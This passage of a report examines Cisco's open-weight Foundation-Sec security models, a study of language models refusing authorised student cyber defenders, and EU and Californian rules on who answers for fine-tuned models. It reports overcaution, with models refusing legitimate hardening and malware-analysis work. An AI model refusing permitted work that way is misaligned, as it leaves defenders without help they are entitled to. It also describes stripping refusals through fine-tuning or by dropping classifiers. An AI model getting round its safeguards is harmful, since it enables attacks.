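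GPT-5 won the other eight tests, some by a wide margin. It was the newest closed model in the comparison and dates from August 2025, so the gap to current models is probably larger. The tests consist of multiple-choice questions and short answers, so they don't show whether a model can investigate a break-in or repair a program. In December 2026 Cisco released a benchmark for that kind of work. *Sec-ACE* (Yang and Karbasi, 2026) describes it as covering analysis, exploitation, defence and repair.

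The specialised training initially reduced the model's general ability. Weerawardhena and colleagues found that the conversational version scored 60.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 67.9% for Llama and 80.4% for GPT-4o mini. The reasoning version recovered most of the loss, scoring 68.3% to Llama's 69.8% in tests by Yang and colleagues.

### Control over the model, and responsibility for it

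Cisco's main argument for open weights is that they give security teams control over the model. When it released the base model of Foundation-Sec, Cisco said a team can run it on its own machines, including ones with no internet connection. The model fits on a single Nvidia A100 chip, according to Techzine, so a small company could afford to run it. The company with the 400 malware reports could train Foundation-Sec on them without showing them to anyone else.

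The weights also stay the same until the team changes them. A customer who fine-tuned GPT-4.1 will lose the model when OpenAI shuts it down in January 2027, while a downloaded copy of Foundation-Sec will run for as long as someone maintains the hardware. But Foundation-Sec doesn't learn about new vulnerabilities by itself, so the team has to retrain it or supply the information another way.

Cisco's information page for the base model, *Foundation-Sec-8B* (2025), lists the licence as Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the work. The pages for the two later versions, *Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct* (2025) and *Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning* (2026), refer to a separate notice.

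Cisco attached few safeguards and gave the later versions only basic safety training. It tested them on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, including some for malware. The reasoning model refused or safely handled 54% of them on its own and 93% with standing instructions that Cisco wrote. Adding Llama Guard, a separate classifier from Meta, raised this to 98%.

Cisco recommends such extra protection but can't enforce it. Anyone who runs the model can delete the instructions and leave out the classifier, so these safeguards mainly prevent accidents. They may also hinder a security team's work, since HarmBench counts refusing to write malware as a success. Kassianik and colleagues list commercial providers' restrictive safeguards among the barriers to using AI in security. Yet Cisco's technical reports don't test how often Foundation-Sec itself refuses legitimate security work.

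### How often models refused student defenders

The most direct evidence on such refusals comes from Scale AI, which supplies AI training data and tests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyses 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The students were authorised to do this work, so the researchers counted every refusal as a mistake.

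Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B refused 6.6%. The total of 291 refusals implies one answer per prompt, so the models probably got different prompts, which could explain part of the difference in refusal rates.

| Prompts | Refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| Making systems harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
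| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With words such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without such words | 11.2% |
| With a claim of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without such a claim | 11.6% |

The models seem to refuse requests that resemble harmful ones in overall meaning, as a lot of defensive work does, rather than simply reacting to forbidden words. Campbell and colleagues trained one classifier to predict refusals from a numerical representation of the whole prompt, and another from only the presence of attack-related words and claims of authorisation. The first scored 0.83 and the second 0.57, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

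Most surprisingly, students were refused more often when they claimed authorisation by saying they were on the defending team or that the work was for a competition. Campbell and colleagues suggest that such claims mark a request as sensitive, or that models have learned to treat them as a warning sign because attackers make them too. When the researchers removed the claims from refused prompts, the refusal rate for those prompts fell to 13.7%.

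This part of the evidence is thin, though. The published percentages imply that only about 130 prompts contained a claim of authorisation, so the fall to 13.7% is a difference of about ten answers. The researchers also don't report what happened when they sent the refused prompts again unchanged. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so some of those refusals might have disappeared anyway. The highest rate in the study, 50% for prompts with both attack-related words and a claim of authorisation, seems to come from about ten prompts.

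The method of counting refusals also inflates the rates. A program searched each answer for certain phrases, including "potentially malicious". An answer that told a student to isolate a potentially malicious file would therefore count as a refusal, which makes the 34.3% for malware analysis especially doubtful. When three of the researchers judged 200 answers by hand, they found refusals in 35%, compared with the program's 50%. The researchers call their published rates upper bounds.

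Some of the refusals are also easier to defend than the study's title suggests. For a competition try-out, one student asked for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. The request was legitimate, but a provider that sees only the text cannot verify that.

Even if the true refusal rates are half as high, they would matter to a team responding to a live attack. They would matter more for AI agents that work through many steps without a person to rephrase a refused request. An agent might have to investigate an incident, analyse the malware and then secure the system. At the study's rates, and if refusals were independent, it would complete all three steps without a refusal only about 30% of the time.

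All three models date from 2024, so these figures don't describe current models, and Anthropic says it has recently reduced its security blocks. Campbell and colleagues planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they don't report the outcome, so they haven't shown that refusals hurt the students' results.

### The dispute over customisation

Supporters of customisation argue that restrictions mainly hinder defenders. Kassianik and colleagues point out that serious attackers have the computing power and data to train their own models. Campbell and colleagues add that attackers can choose models without safeguards, while defenders usually have to use what their employer approves. Models for attackers already exist, including DeepHat, an open-weight security model that Cisco used for comparison. Its developers deliberately left it uncensored and optimised it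 for offensive work.

In Cisco's view, open models solve the problem because teams can own, deploy and secure them. The best evidence for customisation itself is the improvement over Llama, where the right data raised a small model's score on one useful task by 22 points, to the level of a far larger closed model. A provider that forbids fine-tuning prevents its customers from making similar improvements on their own tasks.

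The providers' best evidence for restrictions is how easily Qi and colleagues removed refusals by fine-tuning, and how many working exploits GPT-6 Cyber wrote. Cisco's own results also support the providers' case, because an 8-billion-parameter open model scored 23 points below GPT-5 on questions that need several steps of reasoning. An attacker with only small open models therefore lacks valuable capability. Larger open-weight models narrow that gap, but AISI still found them months behind the best closed models on security work.

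The argument that serious attackers can train their own models is only partly convincing. OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss suggests that fine-tuning an open model wouldn't make it as capable as a frontier model, but attackers who can manage with a weaker model can already use DeepHat.

The evidence on refusals doesn't settle whether customers should be able to fine-tune closed models. Campbell and colleagues measured refusals that providers had trained into their models. Providers can correct these without opening fine-tuning to customers, by training the models on harmless requests they wrongly refused. The study supports improving how models refuse requests, and supports customer fine-tuning only if providers fail to make those improvements.

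### Prompting, tools and vetted access as substitutes

Prompting is often enough when a team can use a strong closed model. In Yang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 scored 69.6 at identifying attack techniques in a description without any security training by Cisco, while Foundation-Sec's reasoning model scored 49.1 after all of its training. For this task, a team without confidentiality concerns would do better to prompt GPT-4.1 well, or its successor once OpenAI retires it.

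Tools can supply facts that a model never learned. Google's Sec-Gemini, a security model with access to live threat intelligence, scored 86.1% at naming the type of weakness behind a known flaw, compared with 72.0% for the first Foundation-Sec model. The comparison isn't quite fair, since a live service might look up the answers in public databases. But an analyst studying a published flaw can use those databases too, and has no reason to rely instead on what a model learned in training.

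Vetted access addresses refusals most directly, because it doesn't rely on an unverified claim of authorisation in a prompt. Campbell and colleagues want something similar, since real security teams work with explicit authorisation tied to a person's role. But vetted access doesn't let a team keep all its data on its own machines, and it doesn't help people who don't qualify.

Fine-tuning has a measured advantage mainly for narrow, repeated tasks on a small model:

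- **Classifying flaws.** Foundation-Sec beat Llama by 22 to 23 points at naming weakness types, and matched GPT-5 at a small fraction of the size.
- **Extracting attack techniques from reports.** Kassianik and colleagues report that Foundation-Sec, fine-tuned for this task, did over 10% better than Llama 3.1 8B. This was an internal test, with no large closed model for comparison.
- **Finding the files that contain a known type of flaw.** Cisco released two tiny open-weight models for this in 2026, Antares-350M and Antares-1B. They search a company's code step by step and rank the suspicious files for an analyst to check. Verdict's *Cisco launches Antares AI models for code vulnerability detection* reports Cisco's claim that they outperform several larger open and closed models. Cisco did the testing and also built the 500-task benchmark.

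In all three cases, the advantage is in cost and privacy as much as in accuracy. ITPro's *Cisco just launched two cyber-focused small language models* quotes Cisco's Amin Karbasi on the benefit of not sending sensitive code to the cloud. A bank checking millions of lines of its own code every night may prefer a small local model even if a frontier model would find slightly more flaws.

Cisco uses its own model for modest work of this kind. A later version of Foundation-Sec writes a weekly email that summarises unusual logins and other identity risks for customers of Cisco's Identity Intelligence product. More than 2,000 customers rely on the email, according to Zawya's *Cisco Duo expands identity risk visibility with Cisco Foundation AI*. Summarising a week of logins doesn't require GPT-6 Cyber, and the records are the kind of data a company might not want to send elsewhere.

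For harder problems, Cisco also works with closed models and their makers. OpenAI named it as a partner for Daybreak, and in November 2026 Cisco (2026) announced an open-source project with OpenAI to help infrastructure defend itself against attacks. The company with the 400 reports could divide its work similarly, training Foundation-Sec to write its reports in-house and using a vetted account with OpenAI or Anthropic for malware that the small model can't explain.

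## European and Californian rules on who answers for a modified model

Cisco took one of Meta's models, trained it further and published the result under its own name. The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, which normally means whoever develops the model and places it on the market under their own name. The Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

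### The one-third threshold

The Commission measures training in floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model matches the most advanced models in capability and poses "systemic risk", the risk of large-scale harm that can spread through the many products built on it.

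A company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator for such a change is

operations used for the modification > ⅓ × operations used to train the original model.

Developers often keep the original model's training compute secret. If a customer doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for an original model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. If the developer of a model with systemic risk used 10²⁶ operations, the fallback is ten times lower than the true threshold, so a customer could become a provider because it had no way to find out the real figure.

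A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and new training data, and its copyright duties cover only that data. If it's based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there. But if the original model has systemic risk, the company takes on all the extra duties for such models and must notify the Commission within two weeks.

The threshold is only an indicator, and the guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment. In principle, a small modification that greatly increased systemic risk could make a company a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is narrower, describing modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute.

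The EU has since amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* describes later deadlines for high-risk AI systems and a new ban on some sexual imagery, but mentions no change to the test for modified models. It also dates the guidelines to July 2026, probably by mistake. The official publication page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), lists the date as 18 July 2025.

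### How far a small fine-tune falls below it

Suppose the company with the 400 malware reports fine-tunes an open-weight model that has 100 billion weights and took 10²⁵ operations to train. All the figures for its job are illustrative. Each report, with the analyst's notes, is 2,500 tokens long, which makes a million tokens in total, and the company trains on them three times. The European Commission gives an approximation for models of this type,

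C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is the number of operations, P the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The job therefore takes

6 × 10¹¹ × (3 × 10⁶) = 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations.

The threshold is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The fine-tune is about 1.85 million times too small to reach it. The company would need about 740 million reports to reach it in the same three passes.

Reinforcement fine-tuning can use more computing than the formula suggests, because the model generates many answers to each question. For models with systemic risk, the Commission counts the computing used to generate private training data, including data the developer discards. Even if this made the total a hundred times larger, the threshold would still be 18,500 times higher.

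Much larger projects also stay below the thresholds. Cisco trained a model with 8 billion weights on 5.1 billion tokens of security text in a single pass, which works out to about 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations. Even the lower fallback threshold is about 136 times higher, so by this measure Cisco didn't become a provider when it released its first security model.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours to train, so the threshold for modifying it is about 700,000 hours on the same chips. At an illustrative $2 an hour, those hours would cost $1.4 million. An attacker with $1 million, the minimum budget OpenAI assumed in its experiment, would stay below the threshold. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking".

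### Customer fine-tuning and the original provider

In the example, the company holds the weights. When a customer fine-tunes a closed model through the provider's service, it's less clear who has modified the model. The guidelines leave this to case-by-case assessment and name control over the weights as a factor that may be important. OpenAI keeps the weights on its service, which suggests it would remain responsible even for a very large customer fine-tuning job. Neither the Commission's guidelines nor its FAQ includes a decision on such a case.

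Further training by the original provider, or on its behalf, doesn't create a new model in the Commission's view. It is part of the same model's "lifecycle", which begins with the first large training run and continues after release. If OpenAI made GPT-6 Cyber by training Astra further, the two are probably one model under the Act, and OpenAI's duties for Astra would then cover GPT-6 Cyber as well.

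For a model with systemic risk, the provider must:

- test it, including by attacking its safeguards
- assess and reduce its systemic risks throughout its lifecycle
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and the machines it runs on from theft and misuse

The Commission makes those who modify a model beyond the threshold responsible because, it argues, the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a modification will change the systemic risk. This implies that the provider should be able to foresee the effects of smaller modifications, and so has to consider them. Researchers have shown repeatedly that fine-tuning weakens refusals, so a provider that sells fine-tuning could hardly claim that it couldn't foresee this effect.

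Providers can show that they meet these duties by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to models with systemic risk, not to the products built on them, but signatories agree to consider how others can reasonably be expected to build a model into their software. The chapter also calls for safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks. A provider that let customers fine-tune freely would have trouble meeting that standard if its only safeguard was training the model to refuse harmful requests.

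The Code lets providers choose their safeguards. Its examples, as summarised by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, include training a model to refuse harmful requests and phasing in access, starting with registered users. OpenAI's Daybreak and Google's Fairwind Program resemble the second example. A provider could also phase in fine-tuning, as Microsoft does by approving customers for GPT-5, but the Code does not require phased access.

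A company that stays below the threshold can still have legal duties. If it builds the tuned model into a product, it may be the provider of an "AI system", which is subject to separate rules. The guidelines don't cover liability, including who pays if a modified model helps someone break into a hospital's network.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test a model itself, and require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

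The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered safety, security, independent testing and the monitoring of models in use. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. Neither account mentions questions about fine-tuning, though monitoring models in use could include tuned versions.

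The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models into compliance if they were on the market before 2 August 2025. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini qualify, but OpenAI will have closed its fine-tuning service for them by then. GPT-5, which approved Microsoft customers can fine-tune, came out a few days after the cut-off, so it does not qualify.

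### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier models", those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

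Under SB 53, a company is a "frontier developer" only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing to pass the limit. The law has no one-third rule for companies that modify someone else's model. The company with the 400 reports would be about 56 million times below the limit, even if it had started from a frontier model.

SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define a substantial modification by the amount of computing used. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a report.

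California's standard is more flexible than the EU's ratio. A developer could treat the loss of refusals as a substantial change even if the training used very little compute. GPT-6 Cyber seems like a good candidate for its own report, since OpenAI trained it to refuse less and to exploit flaws better. But the developer sets the criteria, so one that wants to write fewer reports has an incentive to define "substantial" narrowly.

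| | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Line for the most capable models | More than 10²⁵ operations (presumption) | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Outsider who fine-tunes a model | Indicator: more than a third of the original computing | Covered only if its own training passes the limit |
| Further training by the developer | Same model, continuing duties | New report if the modification is substantial |
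| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

### Computing as a measure of danger

The European and Californian laws both use the amount of computing to decide who is responsible for a modified model. But fine-tuning on ten examples was enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, so a company can make a model far more willing to help with attacks while staying well below either law's limit.

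The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities, but uses it because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that companies can estimate fairly easily. Comparing the compute used for a modification with that used for the original training also treats large and small models alike, because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. The Commission may consider benchmarks in future when deciding which models are general-purpose.

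There is a reasonable case for this approach if the aim is to find modifications that add ability. OpenAI's training of gpt-oss on hacking exercises added almost none, and its general training took vastly more resources than a typical customer job. The AI Act also ties systemic risk to capabilities, and the Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason for keeping a model out of the systemic-risk class.

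But the same reasoning makes it hard to deal with a model that has lost its refusals. Suppose someone downloads an open-weight model with systemic risk, uses a few hundred examples to train away its refusals, and publishes the result. The training uses far less compute than the threshold, and the model's abilities stay the same. The Commission could argue that the systemic risk has changed significantly, but the guidelines don't explain whether losing safeguards counts as such a change. The original developer still has duties but can't recall the copies.

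The gap matters less for closed models, whose providers can still test and monitor tuned versions and can do so better than a small customer could. If every firm that fine-tuned a model on a few hundred documents had to assess the risk of large-scale cyberattacks, most would probably give up fine-tuning. Someone who wanted to use the model for crime would ignore the rule.

### No duty to refuse customers

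Neither law requires a provider to refuse any particular kind of fine-tuning for security work. OpenAI could reopen its service, and Anthropic could let customers train its newest models, as long as they met their other duties. In an extreme case, the Commission could order a provider to reduce a risk, and restricting fine-tuning might be the quickest way to comply. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish their safety plans and follow them.

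The Digital Omnibus comes closer to imposing such a duty, but in another field. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not place an AI system on the EU market without reasonable measures to stop it from creating child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A company that sells customised image generators may therefore have to refuse some customers.

EU law gives providers of open-weight models without systemic risk a reason to allow customisation. They are exempt from some documentation requirements only if the licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. They may verify users' identities and forbid especially dangerous uses, but they would lose the exemption if the licence prohibited fine-tuning.
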